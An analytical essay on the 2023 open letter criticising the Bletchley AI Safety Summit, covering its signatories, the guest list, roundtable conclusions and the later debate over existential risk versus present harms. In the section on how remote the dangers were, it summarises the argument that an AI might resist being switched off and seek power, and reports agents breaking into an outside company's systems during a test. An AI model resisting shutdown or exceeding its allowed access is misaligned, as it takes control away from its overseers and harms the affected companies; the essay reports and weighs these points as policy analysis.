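# The October 2023 open letter calling the Bletchley AI Safety Summit a "missed opportunity"

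## What did the letter say, and who was behind it?

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, about his forthcoming AI Safety Summit. They called the summit "a missed opportunity". They complained that it left out the people most affected by AI and focused on distant dangers, while the companies building the technology tried to shape the rules for it. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two British campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group.

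### The summit

The summit met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house north-west of London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for the public, limited the summit to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best then available. The government singled out two dangers, misuse (such as help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to existing international bodies and each country's own policymaking, to avoid duplicating their work. It also wanted a small meeting, of about 100 people.

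Sunak gave his reasons on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He argued that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely cases, humanity could lose control of it. Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over". But he said leaders had to act, because the consequences would be so serious and so many of the developers were themselves warning of them. He added that only the companies making the models were testing their safety, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He thought the state should learn to test the models before legislating, because nobody could write a sensible law for something they did not yet understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, covering risks from bias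 and misinformation to the most extreme.

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a statement of shared concern about frontier AI, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On the second day, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release, and the UK launched its institute. The signatories wrote their letter before the summit, so they were criticising its plan and guest policy.

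### The argument

The letter is about 300 words long, and the TUC reproduced it in full in its press release. It opens with a line from the government's introduction, in which officials predicted that AI would "fundamentally alter the way we live", work and deal with each other. The signatories argued that if AI is going to change everyone's life and work, the people affected have a claim to take part in the discussion, yet the summit had "marginalised" them. The phrase "missed opportunity" also appears in that introduction, where officials warned that turning away from the risks would be "a monumental missed opportunity for mankind", though the signatories may or may not have intended the echo.

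The signatories called the involvement of civil society (organisations outside government and business, such as charities, campaign groups and trade unions) "selective and limited", which concedes that there was some. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* put the charge more strongly, reporting that the letter had found no representation of workers or affected communities. The milder wording is easier to defend, because at least one signatory was represented at the summit. The AI Now Institute, a US research group that studies the power of technology companies, signed the letter, and its executive director, Amba Kak, attended both days. *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023) records Kak telling the assembled leaders and executives that civil society had "woefully few" voices in the room.

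The signatories objected to a "closed door event" that was "overly focused" on speculation about remote existential risks, meaning risks that AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. They criticized how much attention these risks received and did not write that the risks are unreal. But the words "speculation" and "remote", and the quotation marks they put around "existential risks", suggest that they gave the risks little weight.

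The same sentence ends by complaining that the frontier systems came from "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". This worry is usually called regulatory capture, where a regulated industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. The letter contains no evidence that capture had happened, and the sentence is better read as pointing out a conflict of interest. Sunak drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same companies, treating a developer's warning about its own product as a reason to take the danger seriously.

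The signatories contrasted the remote risks with harms that people were already suffering, each described in a phrase or so. One was being "fired from your job by algorithm", an extreme form of algorithmic management, which is the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, discipline or dismiss workers. A ride-hailing platform, for instance, can score its drivers on customer ratings or suspected fraud and close the account of anyone who falls below a threshold. The driver may never learn why or reach a person who can reverse the decision.

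Unfair profiling for a loan is harder to see. A lender's model uses past borrowers' records to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Even if the lender removes ethnicity from the data, a postcode can stand in for it, because people of different ethnic groups and incomes often live in different places. An applicant can then get a lower score because of their neighbours' credit history.

Biometric surveillance identifies people by their bodies, most often by their faces. Police can search a database for a face from a stored image or scan crowds live on camera. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that signed the letter, objected to the UK policing minister pressing forces in England and Wales to double their searches of stored images and to use live scanning more widely. It argued that such surveillance discourages people from speaking and gathering freely.

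Predictive policing software uses past police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The records partly reflect where officers have patrolled, so a forecast can send them back to the same streets, where they make more arrests and add records that reinforce the forecast. The signatories called the practice "discredited" without elaborating. Marion Oswald, a law professor, took a more moderate position on police AI in a paper from the AI Fringe, a programme of public events that ran alongside the summit. Oswald argued that officers have to understand the science and data behind a tool before they can judge whether relying on it satisfies their legal duties.

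The line about small businesses and artists combines two complaints. Kak made the business complaint at Bletchley, arguing that ever larger models need chips, cloud computing and data that few companies control, with Nvidia close to a monopoly in chips and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominant in the cloud. Artists object that AI companies train models on their work without permission and then offer a cheap substitute for it. In a separate open letter that week, twenty founders of AI companies also worried about big tech's dominance. But TechInformed's *Tech leaders challenge UK PM Rishi Sunak ahead of AI Summit* reports that they asked for access to public datasets and more use of AI in government departments, neither of which the coordinators' letter mentions.

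All of this supports the demand that a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work after it. The signatories did not explain "equal". It could mean only being invited, or it could mean that unions and campaign groups should help draft the declaration, which was an agreement between governments.

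The signatories also claimed that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They did not explain how, but the inspectors, complaints procedures and legal powers that a country needs to deal with a biased lending model could plausibly also help it deal with a dangerous frontier model. The letter's argument relies heavily on this disputable claim, which lets the signatories put present harms first without admitting any loss to long-term safety.

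In the letter, the signatories did not ask Parliament to pass a specific law or create a specific institution, and they did not ask Sunak to halt work on frontier risk. Individual signatories were much more specific in their own statements. Amnesty International wanted regulation with human rights at its centre, and ARTICLE 19 wanted the government to roll back mass surveillance. Fewer people and groups would probably have signed a letter that demanded either. But the broader demand was one that a government could claim to have met by inviting a few more participants.

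### The coordinators and the signatories

The TUC brings together 48 unions with 5.5 million members. Its assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, argued that AI was already deciding how people work, who gets hired and who gets fired, and that "tech bros and politicians" should not be the only ones to shape it. Connected by Data, which Jeni Tennison founded, campaigns for communities to have a say in decisions about data and AI. Its campaigns officer, Adam Cantwell-Corn, argued in the group's press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, that the summit was one symptom of "the unacceptable domination of AI policy by narrow interests" and that policymaking at home and abroad needed a rethink. Cantwell-Corn later announced a move to the TUC as its full-time policy lead on AI in *Adam's leaving blog* (2026).

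Abby Burke, policy manager at Open Rights Group, which campaigns and litigates for privacy and free expression online, argued that the state was itself a source of harm. The letter did not make this argument, which was more awkward for ministers. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Burke said British public bodies were already using automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Burke gave no examples, but Amnesty International did after Sunak, at the Royal Society, praised AI for helping to catch benefit fraudsters. Damini Satija, who headed Amnesty's work on algorithms, replied that the Department for Work and Pensions had unfairly targeted disabled people for fraud investigations in an earlier trial of such technology, and that the Dutch tax authorities had used a discriminatory system to check claims for child benefits.

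Most of the people the letter could claim to represent were trade union members. According to Computer Weekly, the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) represents 191 million members, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) 45 million and the American federation AFL-CIO 12.5 million. These totals overlap because national federations belong to the international ones, and union leaders signed the letter, not their members. The leaders did not oppose AI itself. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, called the exclusion of workers "shameful" but thought AI could improve many jobs, given the right protections and a share of the gains for workers.

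The human rights groups that signed included Amnesty International, Access Now, Liberty, Privacy International and ARTICLE 19. Technology organizations also signed, including the Open Data Institute, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, known for the Firefox browser. Individual signatories included Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Tabitha Goldstaub, former chair of the AI Council, a committee that had advised the government.

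The letter can safely be described as having more than 100 signatories, some of them individuals. The coordinators' press release was inconsistent about the total. It begins with "more than 100 UK and international organisations, experts and campaigners" but a few lines later has "more than 100 civil society organisations". Both can be accurate counts of the same list only if the organisations alone numbered more than 100. Several outlets and signatories repeated the larger claim. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) later used "more than 100 signatories", and the Open Data Institute's *A week in data and AI* (2023) refers to organisations and individuals.

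The British Safety Council's *Working people should have say in AI* makes a similar slip about the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It names the institute itself as a signatory, whereas the press release lists only "individuals associated to" it. The difference matters because the institute had hosted one of the government's four official events in preparation for the summit, so its signature would have meant that an official partner was denouncing the summit.

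### Publicity and the alternative events

The *Financial Times* reported the story first. The coordinators' log, *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), lists 39 online items, two news agencies and eight broadcast entries, including the BBC's main evening television news. Several outlets ran the same agency story, so there were fewer than 39 separate online reports. Even so, the criticism appeared alongside news of the summit in the week when Sunak was seeking attention for it. The letter's website drew about 4,600 visitors.

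On 31 October the coordinators were also on the programme of the AI and Society Forum in London, a gathering of 150 people from civil society that its host, Coldicutt, described in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (2023). Connected by Data ran a workshop there that gave participants 45 minutes to design a better summit. According to Freeguard's *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?*, the organisers offered twelve themes from a parliamentary committee's report, including existential risk, and a few of their own. Participants thought the list focused too much on things and too little on people, so they added more themes. They voted for people power, equity, democracy, regulatory capture and economic growth, none of them from the committee's list.

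Some of the resulting plans were far more concrete than the letter. The equity group wanted computing power to become a basic utility and the large models to be open to all. The democracy group wanted a treaty on regulatory standards, and the group on regulatory capture wanted the government to publish a human rights framework for AI. When the organisers asked for lessons for Bletchley in about five words, the answers ranged from "Resist AI" to "Please make this work well". A sympathetic audience came up with these ideas in under an hour, but they show how many different programmes could fit under "an equal seat at the table".

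The AI Fringe, which ran from 30 October to 3 November, was broader and less oppositional. Its partners included Google DeepMind, the trade association techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society. Its organisers meant it to complement the summit by bringing in subjects and people that the official event left out.

At the Fringe, Connected by Data tried out what public involvement might look like. Its *People's Panel on AI* (2023) describes a plan for the Sortition Foundation to select twelve members of the public at random. Eleven took part. Over four days they attended sessions, questioned experts, tried AI tools and followed the news from Bletchley. They then made seven recommendations, which Davies published in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023). These included a global governing body for AI that included citizens, retraining that employers might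 help to pay for, and something like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators could see what a model had done when things went wrong.

The panel of eleven people was too small to represent the country, and one of the letter's coordinators had organised it. Still, in their verdict on the week, its members did not simply endorse the letter. They wanted to hear more about current harms, especially from social media, and about the power technologists hold. They also welcomed the Bletchley Declaration's recognition of the importance of AI safety, and wanted more on practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction.

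## Was the summit as closed and as dominated by industry as the letter said?

### The guest list

The signatories objected that the summit was a closed event with only a limited role for civil society. The stronger charge, that big tech dominated the summit, comes from the headline of the press release quoting Cantwell-Corn, not from the letter. The official record fully supports the complaint about workers but only partly supports the one about big tech.

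The UK government updated its list of confirmed guests on 31 October, the day after the letter appeared. The list has 120 entries: 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry bodies, 27 governments besides the host, and 7 multilateral organisations such as the United Nations. Industry made up a third of the list, slightly less than academia and civil society together. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 and said half of the 40 were headquartered in the US.

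The 46 were a mixed group, and half of them were academic.

| Kind of organisation | Number | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, academies and academic institutes | 23 | Including the University of Oxford, Stanford University, the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Rights and public-interest groups | 8 | Ada Lovelace Institute, African Commission on Human and People's Rights, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Collective Intelligence Project, Mozilla Foundation, Real ML |
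| Organisations focused on extreme risks | 7 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy |
| Policy institutes | 4 | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, Partnership on AI, RAND Corporation |
| Other research bodies and funders | 4 | Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Cohere for AI, Responsible AI UK, Technology Innovation Institute |

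Some of these placements are debatable. Open Philanthropy funded many causes besides AI, and the African Commission is an African Union body, not a campaign group. Two more organisations concerned with extreme risks, Apollo Research and Conjecture, were listed on the industry side. But moving a few names would not change the overall balance much. Rights and public-interest groups had about one entry in fifteen.

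Two of the letter's signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla (through its foundation), were on the list. The list also included techUK, which represents technology businesses, but no trade union or other organisation representing workers. In Open Rights Group's press release, Kate Bell of the TUC complained that both unions and "wider civil society" lacked proper representation. She was right about unions, but whether she was right about the rest of civil society depends on how many places would have been enough.

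Unions were absent because of the subject the government chose. Before the summit, Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer and former general secretary of the TUC, asked whether ministers planned to invite a TUC representative. Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary records, lists the reply under 26 October. Viscount Camrose, answering for the government, did not address the invitation, but wrote that the summit was "not focused on AI's impact on the labour market and workers' rights", thanked the unions for their engagement so far and looked forward to more of it afterwards. That reason is consistent with leaving unions out of a discussion of bioweapons, but it is weaker for a summit that also had a session on AI's effects on society. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told Computer Weekly at Bletchley that she would like more unions, workers and "ordinary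 people" at future summits, because AI was going to change the workplace.

A list of organisations is a poor guide to influence. It does not show how many people each one sent, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives only a total of about 150 representatives. In January 2024 the government was still promising to publish a more detailed list. More importantly, the guests had very different bargaining power. A company that has trained a frontier model knows more about it than any other guest and can grant or refuse access to it. A government that wants to test the model, but has no law to compel the company, needs the company's cooperation in a way that it does not need a charity's.

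Delegates gave different accounts of how this worked in practice. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that Vidushi Marda of Real ML, a non-profit, found most of the consequential decisions "pretty opaque" even from inside. Amba Kak told Perrigo that industry had completely captured the conversation. But Van Huffelen said that when the companies presented their safety policies, many people from governments, research institutes and non-profits replied that these were not good enough. She came away wanting regulation as fast as possible. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the organisers kept the press out of the roundtables. In that sense "closed door" was accurate, though it also describes most diplomacy, and delegates may well speak more frankly in private.

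### Who was in the room on the second day

The second day was more exclusive. The UK government had announced in its programme that Sunak would convene "a small group of governments, companies and experts" while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met her foreign counterparts separately. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) describes two sessions led by Sunak. He planned the first for a few governments and international bodies, including the US, the EU and the UN. He also invited leading AI companies to the second, on testing new models, along with some academics and civil society representatives.

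Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had been Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the selection to MPs a week later. According to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), the day had a separate invitation list that included nine developers. Seven had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a French company that favours releasing its models openly, and Elon Musk's AI company. The governments invited were "like-minded" ones that already cooperated on security.

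China was not among them. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that China did not attend the second day, but Clifford told the MPs that it had joined Donelan's parallel meeting, which was open to ministers from all 28 countries. He said there had been no quarrel. He explained that Western AI companies did not serve customers in China, that Chinese companies did not serve customers elsewhere, and that the planned testing was too intrusive for countries without close security ties to share.

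The UK government's statement on the testing session lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately), but no civil society organisations. Civil society was present, however, as the chair's summary mentions its representatives and Kak addressed the leaders that day. Her published reaction concerns testing commitments that Sunak had "just announced", which suggests she was commenting on a finished agreement. She called it fragile until lawmakers put it into national regulation, and asked what would happen to AI systems already on sale with known effects on jobs and privacy.

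The complaint about corporate influence is strongest on the testing plan, which was among the summit's most concrete results. Governments agreed the plan with the companies whose products they meant to test. They had a practical reason, since only the companies could open their models to inspection. But Clifford acknowledged to the MPs that the agreement was not law and that a company could in theory walk away from it at any time. Civil society groups at the summit could criticise the terms but were not party to the agreement.

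### What the delegates discussed

The agenda for 1 November was broader than the letter suggests. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) sets out the conclusions of eight roundtables. The first four dealt with risks from misuse, unpredictable leaps in what models can do, loss of human control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. The last of these included election disruption, online safety and global inequality. The next four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

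No AI company chaired any of the summit's roundtables. Ministers from Canada, Singapore and the UK chaired three, and the UK's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, chaired a fourth. The other chairs came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Stanford University, the Carnegie Endowment and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with technology companies among its members. Chairs do not control what company delegates say, but they do shape the accounts that outsiders read afterwards. Several of those accounts included conclusions unwelcome to industry. The roundtable on developers concluded that company safety policies were only a baseline and did not replace regulation, and the scientists' roundtable wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies selling AI.

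Existential risk was the main subject of only one session, on loss of control, which Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired. Participants concluded that current systems did "not present an existential risk", because they needed human prompting and generally failed when asked to plan over time. They thought nobody knew whether developers could ever build a system that would substantially escape human control, but that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. Governments, they therefore thought, might want to restrict or even pause some frontier development. The discussion was speculation about a remote danger, as the signatories had complained, but the chair's account presents that danger as an open question.

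Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Institute chaired the roundtable on society, which reached conclusions close to the letter's. Her summary used the word "existential" for present dangers, describing known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The participants wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and to test models in the settings where people use them. They also wanted governments to involve a wide range of citizens, including young people, for example on advisory boards. That is a milder version of the "equal seat" the signatories wanted, because governments can ignore their advisers.

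Clifford told the MPs that staff of the new AI Safety Institute opened each roundtable with a presentation. In one, on bias, they showed that a model gave less ambitious advice when cues in the question suggested that the person asking was working class. Clifford mentioned this to rebut reports that the organisers had excluded bias from the summit.

Even so, the chairs' summaries of the eight roundtables do not mention dismissal by algorithm, unfair loan decisions, facial recognition or predictive policing, the harms the signatories had listed. The summit focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A bank's credit model or a police force's face-matching software is usually a specialised system built for one task, so it fell outside the discussion, even in the session on society. The signatories exaggerated when they called the summit "overly focused" on existential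 risk, as most of the sessions were about other things. Their objection to the focus on frontier systems was better founded, because that focus excluded much of what was already hurting people.

Kak welcomed the attention to nearer-term risks and thought the organisers had widened the scope late in the process. If so, at least some of the widening came before the letter, since the programme published on 16 October already included the society roundtable and listed bias among its subjects. The signatories could have acknowledged this in their letter two weeks later but did not.

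### The government's case

Sunak does not seem to have published a reply to the letter. The closest thing to an official answer came from Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, at the same committee hearing, after the Labour MP Dawn Butler told him that some organisations had felt left out. Mian did not mention the letter. He thought that press reports had "massively oversold" a split between civil society groups interested in present-day risks and technical organisations interested in existential ones. He argued that the guest list did not fit either category and that companies also worked on bias and transparency. The mix of guests in the table above supports his point about the guest list, but it does not explain why unions were missing.

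The UK government's fuller defence was that the summit was only one part of a larger programme. In its summary of the preparations, it noted that attendance was limited and pointed to 24 earlier events, most with a minister present. It worked with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK, the Alan Turing Institute, the British Standards Institution and Founders Forum, a network for entrepreneurs. Hundreds of people and organisations took part, and more joined online. Participants raised concerns about deepfakes, job losses, biased systems and financial crime. Some warned that complicated rules could favour the technology giants and lead to regulatory capture, which also worried the letter's signatories.

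The consultation was a serious effort, and a meeting of 150 people cannot include everyone affected by AI. But it gave participants no say over the outcome, and the public cannot tell what effect it had. Officials did not attribute the views they reported, and warned that a view in the summary might come from a single participant. None of the six partners was a union or a campaign group.

The government also argued that it was dealing with wider harms elsewhere. Camrose told O'Grady that the government had asked regulators in a March policy paper to apply principles such as fairness and contestability, and that existing equality, data protection and employment law already protected people at work. At the hearing, Mian also argued for relying on regulators' current powers. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the committee, was unconvinced. He pointed out that the official standard for public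 bodies to disclose their algorithms was voluntary and had produced only six reports. He also thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if no regulator needed its powers adjusted for AI. If the wider work was this limited, relying on it to address wider harms was riskier than ministers suggested.

Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture. He argued that the summit had placed its demands on a handful of very large corporations and spared small businesses, on the principle that anyone building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny. This answers one version of the charge, in which big companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them. A voluntary testing agreement gives less reassurance about another version, in which companies steer governments away from binding rules and towards promises.

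### Verdicts from inside the summit

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, wrote one of the better defences of the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that critics were comparing it with an ideal summit that nobody had offered to hold. Britain had not competed to host it, as cities do for the Olympic Games, and he argued that without Sunak's initiative there would have been no such meeting and AI would have advanced without this kind of debate. He compared this with the early internet, whose designers did not foresee how people would abuse it and left later generations to deal with cyberattacks. He also praised the decision to invite China, since global rules would mean little without it.

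Martin conceded a good deal of the criticism. When asked whether the right people were there, he said part of the answer was "of course not". He also thought "conference" was a more honest word than "summit". He shared some of the signatories' worry about priorities, recalling that governments had once prepared for a catastrophic "Cyber Pearl Harbor" while criminals exploited ordinary software flaws on an industrial scale.

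His argument supports holding the summit but does little to justify the guest list, because the government could also have invited a few union representatives. Nobody has suggested that China or the companies would have stayed away if it had.

Some of the invited civil society participants were more critical on the first evening. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), seven organisations and five individual experts called on governments to enforce existing laws and add new ones, including compulsory independent testing, legal liability and penalties. Like the signatories of the letter, they argued that the institutions a country needs to handle current problems would also prepare it for future ones. They admitted that their views were those of "a limited few", because the government had invited only a small subset of the civil society groups working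 on AI.

This admission was awkward for the organisers because it came from the people whose presence was supposed to show that the summit was inclusive. The signatories included Schaake, whom the government had picked to chair the session on society, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks and so had less reason than most to resent the agenda. The think tank's support suggests that discontent with the guest list went beyond the groups that wanted to talk about present harms. The participants especially wanted more people from outside the rich countries of the Global North. Marda, who is based in Bangalore and whose organisation also signed, asked why a supposedly global conversation had drawn its civil society guests mostly from the US and the UK.

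## Did the focus on future risks come at the expense of present harms?

The signatories called existential risk remote and speculative, implied that the attention it received left less for people whom AI was already harming, and thought that dealing with present harms would prepare society for future ones. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a minister could rightly fear that AI might one day kill everyone and still neglect workers in 2023, while talk of extinction could be baseless without diverting attention from those workers.

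### How remote were the dangers?

A common argument that AI could cause extinction starts from the idea that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. A system cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with more money or computing power. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist human control whatever its purpose. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, challenges recent versions of this argument and adds that the other leading argument, in which AI rapidly improves itself, has also met objections. It cites Sunak's summit as an example of political concern that ought to rest on a stronger case.

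A House of Lords committee was also sceptical. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee thought fears for humanity's existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it could not rule out a catastrophe.

The best reply is that a danger can be unlikely and still deserve attention. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggested commercial aviation as a crude guide, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. With eight billion people alive, a one in 10 million chance of extinction would amount to 800 deaths on average, about two full jumbo jets.

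One objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price answered that the probabilities claimed for AI were far from tiny, but his answer depends on estimates that critics dispute. His rule also covers only when a government should stop ignoring a danger, not how much of a two-day summit to spend on it, which is what the signatories had complained about.

The evidence has changed since then. As late as December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* called existential-risk discourse "speculative ideology" and recommended assigning a low probability to near-term catastrophe until there was concrete, replicable evidence of the necessary capabilities and failures. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR described how AI agents had broken into an outside company's systems during a security test ("Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning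 and collaboration..."). The break-in was a real, small-scale loss of control, which the Bletchley delegates had discussed mainly as a future possibility, though a single incident does not show that AI could wipe out humanity.

Company heads also became more worried, or at least more outspoken. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development. "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call. In November Amodei proposed legislation, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed as "regulatory capture". The signatories voiced the same suspicion in 2023, and it now also comes from opponents of regulation. Extinction is still speculation, but "remote" was a poor description of the risk of losing control of AI systems.

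Evidence about present harms varies in strength too. *Humanity in the Age of AI* counts job displacement among the massive harms that AI has already caused, but studies published in 2026 are more mixed. "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had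 also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

None of this is evidence against the letter's example of workers being fired by algorithms, which can happen even while total employment rises. The studies do weaken the summit's distinction between frontier AI and everyday harm, since general-purpose models are now among the suspected causes of young people's difficulties.

### Did existential risk crowd out present harms?

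Critics of existential-risk talk usually call this the distraction argument. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes it as a claim about finite talent, funding and attention. If these go to unlikely catastrophes, people who already suffer discrimination have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with the speculative risks.

Researchers have tested the part of this claim that concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or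 about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
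|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about current harms. In the first study, they raised concern about both. In the second, concern about current harms fell by 0.42 points, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

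This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but an official who spends a year studying bioweapons cannot spend that year studying lending decisions. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas ministers heard warnings from company heads and famous scientists for months. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

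For *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed 167 papers. They sorted the risks and harms they found into 14 categories, with effects on individuals, society and the natural world. Many of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. But they thought the Bletchley summit and a parallel process run by the G7 group of rich countries had prioritized technical safety and speculative catastrophe, which left a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

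They attributed the gap partly to who makes the decisions. When recruitment software turns out to be racially biased, for instance, a campaigner may see a violation of rights where the company sees a risk to its reputation. The people AI harms most are seldom present when governments choose between these descriptions. The review makes a good case that governments neglected harms that researchers had already documented, but it does not show displacement, which would mean that governments would have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

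Ciaran Martin, the former cyber-security chief who defended the summit, cited old warnings of a "Cyber 9/11" as a case of future risks drawing attention from present ones. In his Blavatnik School of Government article he wrote that governments had issued the warnings in good faith but had diverted effort from ordinary software flaws to a threat that turned out to be almost non-existent. Martin accepted that somebody should monitor existential risk, but he worried about "the balance of finite effort". His experience makes that worry hard to dismiss, though he gave no figures for the diverted effort. A disaster that did not happen is also weak evidence about a different one, and preparing for it was not necessarily a waste.

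*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attack on the distraction argument. It reconstructs the argument as a claim that existential-risk talk distracts from real harms through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each supposed effect, the paper examines whether it is happening, whether existential-risk talk caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

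They found most of the links weak. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. Executives dominate policy in many industries, and they normally play dangers down, as tobacco companies did. Google had apologised for biased and inaccurate images and switched the feature off, rather than changing the subject to the future. California's governor had signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. The philosophers also doubted that attention is fixed, since a large danger can draw interest to smaller ones.

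They conceded that some distraction was possible, for instance if a regulator had to choose between cleaning biased data and guarding against a system that escapes control. One of them, Risto Uuk, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, though their reasoning should be judged on its merits. A bigger weakness is that most of their political examples are American. They did mention Bletchley, arguing that an international summit can reasonably specialise, just as climate summits concentrate on global warming rather than air pollution. That defence depends on somebody else dealing with AI's present harms.

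### What happened in Britain

The AI Safety Institute is a useful test because the government promised that it would address both future risks and present harms. Sunak had said it would explore "all the risks", and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four priorities for early testing, one of which was societal impacts, including privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The promise was limited, because the institute would study only advanced AI and would not be a regulator. It might have found that a chatbot gave biased advice, but it could not have helped someone whose bank had unfairly refused them a loan.

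The UK government withdrew part of the promise on 14 February 2025, when its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, said its work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the founding paper.

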